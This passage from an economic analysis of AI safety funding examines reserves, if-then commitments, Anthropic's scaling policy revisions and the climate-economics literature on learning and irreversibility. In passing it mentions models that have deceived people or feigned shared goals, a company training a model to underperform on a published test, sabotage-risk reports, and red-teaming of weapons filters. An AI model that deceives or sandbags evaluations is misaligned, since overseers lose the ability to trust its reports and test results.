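Much of the promised new giving may also go to causes other than AI safety. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reported that Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. If much of the money goes to reducing inequality, safety organisations will have less use for spare capacity, but their current donors will be harder to replace.

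Selling shares and giving the money away are separate decisions. A donor can sell private stock, buy shares in public AI companies, and keep much of the possible growth while still being able to make a grant on any day. The type of account that holds the money also limits what it can fund. One participant in the 2025 debate had put savings into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities over time. A year later, they thought the best opportunities were ones that such a fund isn't allowed to support, so the money had lost much of its option value even though it was unspent.

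## The case for deciding the responses in advance

Funders who save and funders who spend early both expect to revise their plans when the evidence about AI changes. On the fourth view, a funder should decide now how it will respond. It should write a feedback policy that other people can read, linking something observable, such as a test result, to a later action, and then follow it.

### What a written rule adds to replanning

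A replanner responds to news too, but nobody can prepare for a response that the replanner hasn't chosen yet. A foundation that has decided to triple its technical grants after a certain signal can choose the recipients, check their finances and agree on hiring plans beforehand. In the three-period example with a strict ramp-up limit, preparing for the signal accounted for more than half of the gain.

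Outsiders can also prepare if they know the rule. A university might start a doctoral programme because it knows which result would bring the money to expand it. Another donor might fund something the rule doesn't cover instead of that programme.

A rule also lets a foundation's trustees decide at a calmer time. On the day a striking new model comes out, they will hear from applicants, companies and journalists, many of whom have something to gain. A rule with a date in it also makes it harder for trustees to fail by doing nothing, as Tuna and her colleagues did when they waited for more research on lead poisoning.

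However, a promise can be worth making but not worth keeping once others have acted on it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a university must spend 1 million dollars now to be able to train fifty researchers later, when running the programme will cost another 3 million. A foundation promises to pay 6 million if a certain signal comes, which has a 50% chance of happening. The university would then have a surplus of 3 million over its running costs, so its expected surplus is 1.5 million. This is more than the set-up cost, so it goes ahead. But once the signal comes, the university has already spent the first million and would accept anything over 3 million, so the foundation cuts its offer. A university that foresees this never starts the programme. The foundation can make the promise hard to break, for example by putting the 6 million in escrow, or it can look for a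 rule that it will still want to follow when the signal comes.

### A speed limit that the regulator would keep

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a rule exists for a different problem, which is how fast a company should scale up a technology that may prove harmful. That problem has no safety budget or unknown arrival date, so a funder can't use their theorems to decide how much to spend each year.

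In the model, the company bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. Both the company and the regulator can learn how the technology behaves by scaling it up, which is irreversible. They can also learn by waiting at the current scale, but this delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, since some side effects appear only when a technology is both widespread and several years old.

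Using only its own information, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology. That path becomes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale the company may reach by each date. The company pays nothing below the cap and can't exceed it. The cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far from scaling and waiting.

Suppose a technology at small scale is worth 2 to society if it is good and −2 if it is harmful, while at full scale it is worth 10 or −20. If there is a 60 percent chance that it is good, small scale is worth 0.4 on average and full scale −2, so the regulator allows only small scale. A company that gets all of the benefit but bears half of any harm would prefer full scale, which is worth 2 to it on average. If a year's evidence raises the chance that the technology is good to 90 percent, full scale is worth 7 to society, and the regulator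 raises the cap. If the company instead finds out privately, before it starts, that the chance is only 20 percent, it would expect to lose 0.4 even at small scale, so it doesn't start, and society avoids an expected loss of 1.2.

The last case shows why the cap has the best possible worst-case guarantee. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose, and the cap produces that path. If the company knows more, it may stop short of the cap. When a company that is keener to scale than society does this, society has at least as much reason to want it to stop. The company's private knowledge therefore can't make the result worse than the regulator's own path.

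Other rules can match this guarantee only if they use the same cap and let the company reach it without a net payment. For example, a rule might charge a company that stops early and refund the money if it continues to the cap. Partway through, the regulator would want to cancel that charge, because a company with bad news ought to stop. The plain cap has no such charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the full guarantee, which covers both what the company may know and how it may value the outcomes.

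The paper's definition of time consistency is demanding. The company must have nothing to gain from changing its behaviour to influence later rules. The regulator must still want to apply the rule after the technology has grown and after ruling out some of the cases the rule was meant to guard against. Time consistency doesn't protect society against mistakes in the regulator's beliefs, and the paper leaves open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

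A funder can still use the reasoning about time consistency. A rule is easiest to keep when the funder would choose each step anyway, given the evidence it has by then. It will be tempted to drop terms that it added only to influence other people, like the university's extra 3 million dollars.

### Committing before knowing how well safety research works

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can adjust the cap as it learns. But the regulator in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has to make its promises before it learns the most important fact, how much protection a month of safety research provides. The setting is the 18-month takeoff period described earlier, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

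The regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed about 4.8 percent a month and, because a rival could take the lead, that no AI milestone will come more than 12 months late. Whether any rule can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without protection, the danger each month from operating the final model would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to meet the limit. At Gan's fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2. The takeoff period plus the permitted delay gives the lab 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fit implies, no rule can keep both promises.

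Gan's solution is a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year the lab stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the full-speed development path, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the same capability research takes 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The rest also goes to safety, and customers get nothing until the takeoff period ends.

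| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year customer services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Doesn't keep them at the fitted value | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of the fitted value | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the fitted value | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share the spare computing power with customers | The fitted value | 8% | 4.1% |

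Despite its name, learn-then-replay is a fixed schedule. The lab learns how to make AI safer, but it doesn't change the schedule if research goes better or worse than expected. The rule works across a range of cases because the regulator designs it for the lowest research productivity it can't rule out. Evidence is most useful before the regulator writes the rule. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the loss of five-year services would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent.

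The regulator also has to choose whether risk or timing will vary if safety research disappoints. A limit on danger holds the risk steady but delays development, in Gan's simulations by 25 months if research is half as productive as expected and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes the division of computing power keeps the dates steady but lets the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, one such rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development means more months spent operating dangerous models. A safety funder makes a similar choice between promising 10 million dollars a year and promising to pay until a hundred new researchers are at work.

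These figures depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on the assumption that what the lab learns from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stops applying by the end of the takeoff period, learn-then-replay requires research to be more productive than the fitted value.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, discussed earlier, Gan chooses the rule by minimax regret. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe that comes from not knowing how safety research works, and the regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. The regulator doesn't need to assign probabilities to the different ways safety research might work.

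The method also works when the uncertainty is about arrival dates. In the three-period example, the schedule with the smallest maximum regret spends 44.9, 44.9 and 10.1 percent of the budget in successive periods. Whichever date occurs, its payoff is at most 0.073 below the best possible for that date. The schedule is almost the same as the one for even odds, although calculating it requires no probabilities.

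Minimax regret also shows which evidence would improve the commitment. In one of Gan's main cases, the largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether safety work also speeds up capabilities would cut that regret to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged. But a rule with low regret can still be dangerous. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and its regret is small only because an informed regulator could hardly do better with the same set of rules.

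### If-then commitments and their record

AI companies have written rules of this kind since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company delays its release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. His main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests this might mean giving someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of success. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six candidate capabilities.

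People who disagree about AI timelines can agree on such a rule. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strict safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than the tests. The rule also helps companies plan, because a company that forecasts dangerous models in three years knows how long its security team has to prepare.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can run the decisive test, which would be to let novices try to build a weapon, so companies use easier ones, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the capability seems near. Karnofsky also warned that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large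 commercial opportunities, and he allowed for escape clauses in case a less careful rival was about to pull ahead.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In the first year, it failed to meet small parts of the policy. Anthropic's (2026) change log shows that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months. It also didn't design its tests in one area to establish the buffer the policy required, because the available techniques couldn't predict that buffer with confidence.

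In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards it had promised for more dangerous models. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the rule had pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, at reasonable cost. This is the best evidence that deciding in advance leads to preparation. However, in May 2025 the company also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

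The thresholds proved much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The threshold for automating AI research was also hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that this conclusion required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, so that the report wouldn't depend on whether the company judged that a model had crossed the threshold.

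Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. It replaced hard commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on and separate recommendations for the whole industry. In the announcement, the company attributed the change to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the concern that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

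Karnofsky supported the change and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Under his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Critics argued that a rule its author can change at any time isn't a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Both sides can be right about the facts, which is a good reason for a rule to state the conditions under which its author may change it.

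Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. One clarified that the research threshold means AI doubling the pace of overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Another revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists July's version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

In November the company announced that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from that week. A securities filing of 10 November based the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing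 is about where the company's research is heading. But a grantee whose funding depended on that threshold would have had trouble knowing whether to start hiring.

The newer public goals are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty could. The company aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and did so in October 2026. Dated goals like this show whether work is on schedule, but they don't determine what happens if a model becomes dangerous first. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 has a similar gap. As Gan notes, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors, but the accord doesn't set aside any computing power for safety research.

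*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people had written thresholds in 2020, they would have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. Models have now done such things, or nearly done them, and nobody has paused. It is easy to choose thresholds in hindsight that AI has already crossed, but the paper makes a fair point that a warning sign looks less alarming once it has arrived.

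For a funder, an ambiguous threshold is more worrying than a broken promise. A company that pauses loses revenue and falls behind its rivals, whereas a foundation that releases a reserve is only spending money on the purpose it saved for. But a foundation would have just as much trouble telling whether AI had reached the threshold.

### A rule for releasing a reserve

Suppose a foundation has set aside 60 million dollars to spend if AI seems close. It could adopt the following rule.

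| Part of the rule | What the foundation writes |
|---|---|
| Signal | An independent evaluator's results on unpublished research projects that take a skilled person about a month |
| Threshold | An AI system completes at least half of the projects unaided, and a second evaluator confirms it |
| Action | Within a year, pay 50 million dollars to organisations with expansion plans already agreed, and keep 10 million in case of a false alarm |
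| Review date | 1 January 2029. If the signal hasn't come, the reserve goes back into the ordinary schedule |

To choose the threshold, the foundation has to compare the costs of two mistakes. In the three-period example, let m be the money left after period 1, and suppose the rule allows only two actions: spending everything in period 2, or splitting it equally between periods 2 and 3. If AI comes early, splitting the money loses √m − √(m/2), or 0.293√m. If AI comes late, spending everything at once loses 1.414√m − √m, or 0.414√m. With p as the chance of early arrival, spending everything at once is better when

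0.293·p > 0.414·(1 − p)

which means when p is above 59 percent.

The foundation must then translate that belief into a test result. Suppose the result in the table would appear 90 percent of the time if AI is coming early and 30 percent of the time if it is coming late. If the foundation starts from even odds, the result raises the chance of early arrival to 75 percent, and the foundation should release the money. If other news has lowered the chance to 25 percent, the same result raises it only to 50 percent, and the foundation should wait. A threshold based on a test score can therefore go out of date even if the test remains just as accurate, which is one reason to set a review date.

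A noisy signal does the most damage when the rule is all or nothing. Suppose the planner in the three-period example spends 40.7 percent in period 1, as if the signal will be perfect, and then does exactly what the signal indicates. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time, the average payoff is 1.540. If it is right 70 percent of the time, the payoff is 1.486, which is worse than the 1.500 from the best fixed schedule. The rule matches the fixed schedule at an accuracy of about 75 percent. A graded rule is safer. With the 70 percent signal, the planner could spend 92 percent of the remaining money in period 2 if the signal points to early arrival and 67 percent if it points to late arrival, for an average payoff of 1.510.

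Publishing the rule gives people a reason to influence the signal. Organisations waiting for the money might help design a test that current models can pass, and a company that wants to avoid attention might train its model to do badly on it. In the three-period example, the average payoff falls to 1.408 if applicants can always trigger the signal, and is 1.455 if a company can always suppress it. Using two evaluators and unpublished tasks makes both kinds of manipulation harder, but the less outsiders know about the test, the less they can use it to plan.

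Even an accurate signal can come too late. Suppose the first evaluator needs three months and the second another three, the trustees take one month to approve the payments, and the organisations take nine months to hire. The money starts to produce research sixteen months after the model appeared. If a model crosses the threshold only a year before AI arrives, the whole reserve is wasted. The foundation can choose an easier threshold, which will cause more false alarms, or let organisations start hiring after the first evaluator's result.

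Changing course also does harm, since organisations that expand and then shrink lose staff and trust. This justifies ignoring small changes in belief. Suppose the planner in the three-period example starts period 2 planning a four-to-one split, and the chance of late arrival then rises from 50 to 60 percent. Keeping the old split loses 0.3 percent of the value of the remaining money, or 1.1 percent if the chance rises to 70 percent. If changing the plan costs 1 percent of that value, the planner should ignore any rise of less than about 19 points.

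Since the loss again grows with the square of the change, cutting that cost to a quarter only halves the range of changes worth ignoring, to about 9 points. The chance that news will soon reverse is a reason to widen this range, because a planner who reacts to both reports pays for two changes and ends up with the original plan. A foundation could therefore use separate thresholds for speeding up and slowing down, such as expanding its grants when the chance of early arrival passes 60 percent and cutting them back only if it falls below 40 percent.

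## When expected learning lowers early spending and when it raises it

A funder with a rule for responding to a signal still has to decide how much to spend before the signal comes. In the three-period example, the prospect of a perfect signal lowered the best first-period spending from 44.4 to 40.7 percent of the budget. Under a strict ramp-up limit, the same prospect raised it to 50 percent. Economists have disagreed for decades about which result is normal, mostly in work on natural resources and climate change. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's case for waiting is strongest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a road through a forest. Most funders instead choose how much to spend, and for them the effect of expected learning on early spending depends on how well spending in one period can replace spending in another.

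### What counts as better information

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell defined one signal as more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with the first as with the second. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) describes an equivalent condition, that someone could produce the second signal by adding noise to the first.

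Suppose a planner starts with even odds on early and late arrival. A perfect signal moves the belief in early arrival to 0 or 100 percent, and a signal that is right 80 percent of the time moves it to 20 or 80 percent. The average belief is 50 percent in both cases, but the perfect signal spreads the possible beliefs further apart. Someone with the perfect signal could imitate the weaker one by misreporting it a fifth of the time.

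Blackwell's ordering says exactly this about beliefs. Let p be the planner's belief after the better signal and p′ the belief after the worse one. Then

average of φ(p) ≥ average of φ(p′)

for every convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. Spreading beliefs around the same average can only raise the average of such a function.

Not every pair of signals can be ranked this way. For example, an alarm might never ring falsely but miss half of all early arrivals. If it rings, the planner is certain that AI is coming early, and if it stays silent, the planner's probability of early arrival falls to one third. A funder who would change course only when at least 90 percent sure of early arrival would prefer this alarm to the 80 percent signal, while one who would change course only if the chance of early arrival fell below 25 percent would prefer the 80 percent signal.

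### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed how the prospect of a more informative signal changes the decision made before it arrives. Let J(x, p) be the best expected result from the later periods if the planner spends x in period 1 and then holds belief p. The effect depends on the slope of J in x, which is how much one more unit of early spending raises or lowers the later result. If this slope is a convex function of p, better information raises the best level of early spending. If it is concave (curving downwards), better information lowers it. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise early spending and others lower it.

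The proof starts at the best x, where the immediate gain from the last unit spent equals the average later loss. Better information spreads out the beliefs over which the planner averages. This makes the average loss smaller if the slope is convex and larger if it is concave, so the planner adjusts x until the gain and the average loss are equal again.

In the three-period example, let m be the money left after period 1 and p the belief in early arrival. The later periods are then worth

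√m · √(1 + (1 − p)²)

Because the second factor is convex in p, it rose from 1.118 without a signal to an average of 1.207 with a perfect one. Better information makes each unit of reserve more valuable and lowers early spending. Weaker signals have smaller effects. First-period spending falls to 43.8 percent with a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, to 43.0 percent with one that is right 80 percent of the time, and to 42.0 percent with one that is right 90 percent of the time. The alarm that misses half of all early arrivals also lowers it to 43.0 percent.

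A ramp-up limit changes the slope. At the fixed schedule's 44.4 percent, extra first-period spending immediately adds research at a rate of 0.75 per unit. The table shows the rate at which it changes the research that counts later.

| Belief after period 1 | No ramp-up limit | Spending can't grow |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of late arrival | −0.949 | −0.949 |
| Even odds | −0.750 | −0.750 |
| Certain of early arrival | −0.671 | +0.750 |
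| Average of the two certain cases | −0.810 | −0.099 |

With no signal, 44.4 percent is the best amount because the gain of 0.75 and the loss of 0.75 cancel. If a perfect signal is coming and spending can grow freely, the average loss rises to 0.810, so the planner should spend less. If the signal is coming but spending can't grow, the planner should spend more. The average loss is then 0.099, because spending more in period 1 also raises the limit for period 2.

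Under the limit, the slope is slightly concave for beliefs that favour late arrival and turns sharply upwards at even odds. Epstein's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every improvement in information will raise early spending. A perfect signal does raise it, because it moves beliefs to both sides of even odds.

An easier test gives the same answers. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, learning favours flexibility if flexibility makes the information more valuable. The same reasoning applies to any early decision. If the planner starts from the schedule that is best without news, a small change in early spending barely lowers its value, so the planner only has to ask whether the change would make the news more useful. With no ramp-up limit, the perfect signal is worth 0.069 if the planner has spent 40.7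 percent in period 1, 0.066 after 44.4 percent and 0.063 after 50 percent. With the strict limit, it is worth 0.010, 0.027 and 0.063. Spending less early therefore makes the signal more useful when there is no limit and much less useful when the limit is strict.

### Whether one year's work can replace another's

Epstein also found that the usual result can fail even without a ramp-up limit. He considered a person who divides their wealth between three periods. Savings earn a known return after the first period and an uncertain one after the second. The person learns something about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Better information is a reason to save more in the first period, because the person will need money to act on what they learn. But it also makes the later periods better on average, which is a reason to save less for them and spend more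 at first.

Which effect is stronger depends on a number α. Spending w in a period gives the person a benefit of

w^(1−α)/(1 − α)

or log w if α is 1. When α is below 1, better information raises saving. When α is above 1, it lowers saving, and when α is exactly 1, it has no effect.

The three-period example has the same form, with α equal to one minus the exponent on spending. Cook's range for the exponent puts α between 0.4 and 0.9. Within that range, expected learning always lowers early spending if there is no ramp-up limit. The effect shrinks as the exponent falls. At Cook's best guess for the exponent, 0.3, the perfect signal lowers first-period spending from 42.2 to 40.4 percent.

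If the benefit of spending x in a period is log x, the best first-period share is 40 percent with or without the signal. If the benefit is −1/x (α = 2), the signal raises the best share from 36.9 to 38.7 percent. The second case could describe a research group that falls apart in any year without enough funding. Extra money in a good year can't compensate for a very bad one, so the planner uses some of the gain from better information to spend more in the first period.

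Expected learning still lowers early spending if the planner maximises the average logarithm of the total research done by arrival. This planner should spend 45.4 percent in period 1 without a signal and 41.5 percent with a perfect one. The planner is especially concerned about early arrival, because the least research will have been done by then. Without a signal, the only protection is to spend more in the first two periods. A perfect signal after period 1 lets the planner put everything left into period 2 if AI is coming early, so the planner can spend less in period 1.

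The two logarithms have different effects because only the first makes it harder for one period's work to replace another's. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) tested this distinction in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* by simulating Epstein's savings problem, varying aversion to risk separately from willingness to shift consumption between periods. When people shifted consumption readily, better information never lowered their saving, however much they disliked risk. When they were reluctant to shift it, better information could lower saving even if they didn't mind risk much. For a safety funder, the corresponding question is whether spending in 2029 can accomplish what was left undone in 2027.

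Two versions of a training decision show how much this matters. In both, a funder decides how many researchers to train before learning whether AI is close. A unit of safety work is worth 3 if AI is close and 1 if it is far off, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

In the first version, the researchers need project money later, and money can't do the work without them. With n researchers and m of project money, the output is n^(1/4) · m^(1/2). Once the funder knows that a unit of work is worth P, the best project budget leaves a net value of

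P²·√n / 4

Without news, the funder plans for the average P of 2, which gives √n. With news, the average of the two cases is 1.25√n. Each researcher costs the same to train, so the best number grows by a factor of 1.25², or 1.56. A funder who would have trained 100 researchers should train 156, because news is worth more when more trained researchers are ready to act on it.

In the second version, the funder can hire fully trained people later for 25 percent more than the cost of training them now. Work by n people is worth 2P√n. A funder who expects no news trains everyone now because that is cheaper. One who expects news should train only 44 percent as many people now and hire more later if AI turns out to be close. The first version resembles Epstein's example of a firm that buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The second resembles his example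 of a producer who can order equipment early at a low price or late at a high one.

Uncertainty alone doesn't produce these changes. In the first version, a funder who will learn nothing should train 100 researchers whether the possible values are 1 and 3 or 1.9 and 2.1, because the average is the same. A funder who expects news should train 156 in the first case and just over 100 in the second.

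### The dispute over climate policy

Economists applied these ideas to greenhouse gases, where governments expected to learn much more about the damage from warming. Supporters and opponents of early emission cuts both claimed that expected learning supported their position.

Acting early and waiting can each cause an irreversible loss. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, called these sunk costs and sunk benefits. Sunk costs are a reason to wait. If the government makes a coal plant install scrubbers and warming then proves mild, nobody can recover the cost of the scrubbers. Sunk benefits are a reason to act, because if the government waits and warming proves severe, the extra gas will stay in the air for many years.

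Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied two opposing effects of expected learning. A society that expects to learn might emit less now in case the damage proves severe, or invest less in pollution control in case the investment proves unnecessary. As Pindyck describes Kolstad's results, faster learning lowers early emissions when cutting them involves no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them when part of the cost is sunk.

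A society that learns it has emitted too much can usually correct this by emitting less later. The irreversibility of past emissions is a binding constraint only if the society would then want negative emissions. Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, report that Ulph and Ulph (1997) found the constraint binding only under extreme assumptions in an existing climate model. The prospect of learning reduced early emission cuts, typically by a small amount, when the constraint did not bind, and had an ambiguous effect when it did. Kolstad's simulations also rarely reached the constraint, and learning made almost no difference in them as long as investments in pollution control were reversible.

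Karp and Zhang modeled a regulator who keeps learning for as long as the policy lasts. They found that anticipated learning lowers the first period's emission cuts by 16 percent if the regulator's initial estimate of the damage is low, 19 percent if it is moderate and 20 percent if it is high. The regulator can respond to bad news later, which makes it less harmful and reduces the need to prepare for it. If damage turns out to be worse than expected, the regulator eventually cuts emissions more than one who never learns. Even a regulator who begins far too optimistic brings the expected amount of gas close to the ideal path within fifty years.

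This result depends on slow change. In Karp and Zhang's model, ten years of uncontrolled emissions amount to about 15 percent of the carbon already in the air, so a decade without controls does limited harm. But a funder who expects AI within five to ten years may lose a fifth of the remaining time by waiting one year. Karp and Zhang also left out catastrophes, and thought that the risk of an irreversible one would weaken their conclusion and might overturn it.

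Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when learning would justify more caution even without a binding constraint. In their model, people consume a good that may later prove toxic, and scientists learn how toxic it is between the first period and the second. The answer depends on two properties of v(c), the later benefit from consumption c after subtracting any damage:

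A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

Gollier and colleagues proved that expected learning reduces early consumption only if absolute prudence (P) is at least twice absolute risk aversion (A). Absolute prudence measures how strongly people save in response to a future risk. Absolute risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people become better off.

The condition compares two effects. Better information lets people choose the later amount more wisely, so they expect to be better off and can consume more now. The strength of this effect depends on risk aversion, A. But people who will respond to the news also face a more variable future, which gives prudent people a reason to consume less now. The factor of two comes from the curvature of 1/v′, whose second derivative, (A/v′)·(2A − P), is negative exactly when prudence, P, exceeds twice risk aversion.

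With square-root utility, prudence is three times risk aversion, so expected learning lowers early consumption. With logarithmic utility it is twice risk aversion, and expected learning has no effect unless a constraint binds. With utility of −1/c it is one and a half times, and expected learning raises early consumption. Epstein's savings problem has the same three cases. In one simulation with square-root utility, expecting a signal that would move even odds to 70:30 lowered early consumption from 10 units to 4. It fell below 2 when people also couldn't remove the toxic stock later. Gollier and colleagues suggested that some climate models found little effect from learning because they assumed logarithmic utility.

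They also noticed that a different constraint would probably reverse their result. If consumption in the second period can't exceed some multiple of consumption in the first, people may need to consume more now to keep their later choices open. A limit on how fast safety spending can grow has the same mathematical form.

Narain and colleagues thought this literature had made the case for flexibility look too weak. They argued that conditions like the one on prudence are sufficient but not necessary, so learning can favour flexibility even when they fail. Earlier economists had used a numerical example to show that a related condition was necessary. Narain and colleagues changed one of the benefit functions in that example, and learning favoured flexibility again even though the condition still failed.

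Narain and colleagues are right about cases where the slope in Epstein's theorem curves both ways. In those cases, a condition may be necessary for a result to hold for every possible signal but not for the particular signal a funder expects. Their objection is weaker where the slope curves the wrong way throughout, because Epstein's theorem then determines the direction of the effect for every signal. They accept the savings problem with poor substitution as a real exception, though they consider it a somewhat special case.

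Narain and colleagues also questioned what flexibility means, and measured it by the range of output a firm could later produce. Fewer machines give the wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and more machines do if they can't. Epstein had shown that a firm expecting news might buy either more or fewer machines, which seemed to contradict the usual effect. Under the output measure, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible choice in both cases.

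On this definition, learning still favours flexibility, but that no longer implies that a funder should save money. Graham-Tomasi describes a similar definition, in which one position is more flexible than another if it allows every move the other allows, at no greater cost. A foundation with 100 million dollars and no grantmakers isn't more flexible in this sense than one with 80 million and an experienced team, because although it can make a larger single purchase, it can't start fifty good projects next month as the other can.

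### Which loss is harder to reverse under an AI deadline

The word "precaution" can mislead anyone who applies the climate results to AI safety. A government that cuts emissions early preserves the atmosphere's capacity to absorb more gas, which it can use later, while a safety funder who acts early spends money to avoid losing preparation time. Neither the money nor the time can be recovered, and the climate literature doesn't show which loss is larger for AI.

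To find out whether irreversible spending or lost time matters more, a funder, research group or government can imagine each piece of news it might receive and ask what it would then be unable to do. Spending matters more if it would want to recover money or people from an earlier commitment, and lost time matters more if it would want to expand faster than it could. In an analysis of farmland and highways, Epstein adds that a signal affects the early decision only if the constraint would bind after some of its possible messages but not others. For example, a foundation that would be short of people to fund whatever the forecast has no reason to change its current spending in response to a better forecast.

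| Who decides | What early action can't undo | What waiting can't recover | What probably binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-maker | Long grants to one line of work | Trained people and working organisations | Lost time, except for long, specialised grants |
| Research group | Years spent on a narrow method | Staff time, which nobody can store | Lost time for total effort, specialisation for choice of topic |
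| Government | Companies' compliance costs | Expert staff, testing capacity and legal powers | Lost time for capacity, sunk costs for detailed rules |

These entries are inferences, since the economic papers are about land, savings and pollution.

A grant-maker that pays for work one year at a time will still have most of its money when a signal comes, so if AI turns out to be close, it is more likely to run short of good people to fund than of money. In the three-period example, the two irreversibilities cancel when spending can grow by a quarter from one period to the next. A foundation that can expand faster than that without wasting money should keep a slightly larger reserve than its fixed schedule calls for, while one that can't should spend more early on than the schedule calls for.

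Expected learning can favour early spending on one grant and waiting on another, even within the same foundation. Karp and Zhang point out that some research is useful only later and may make it easier to respond to new information, in which case expected learning raises its value. Other investments are better left until people know which technology they will need. A fellowship that teaches researchers to evaluate many kinds of AI system makes it easier to respond to new information, but a specialised laboratory built around one type of model may be better left until later. The foundation could therefore expand the fellowship this year and postpone the laboratory.

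A research group has much less to save, because it can't carry unused researcher time into next year. It can preserve its researchers' ability to change topic by keeping part of their time for general tools and skills. The more it expects to learn about which methods will matter, the weaker the case for committing the whole team to one method now. News about the arrival date affects this choice only if the group would use different methods depending on whether AI were five or fifteen years away. Otherwise, it has no reason to wait for a better forecast.

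Governments can lose a great deal by acting too early or too late. If a rule requires expensive changes to data centres and then proves unnecessary, nobody may be able to recover the money. But a government that waits for clear evidence may have no staff who can test an advanced model and no legal power to demand access to one. Governments can reduce both risks by hiring the staff and passing laws that grant the basic powers early, then adding costly requirements when the evidence supports them.

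Rules with an expiry date are another way to act before the evidence is clear. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, another of Kolstad's 1996 papers, found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can increase flexibility. A temporary AI rule would likewise let legislators reconsider once they knew more, but companies wouldn't recover what they had already spent on complying. Such a rule is therefore best suited to requirements with low set-up costs, such as reporting test results.

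## How much evidence about arrival comes, and how early

Preparing for a signal is worthwhile only if the signal changes beliefs a lot and comes while the funder can still act on it. Forecasts published since 2018, and the evidence that changed them, give a rough idea of how often that happens.

### What one signal does to a belief

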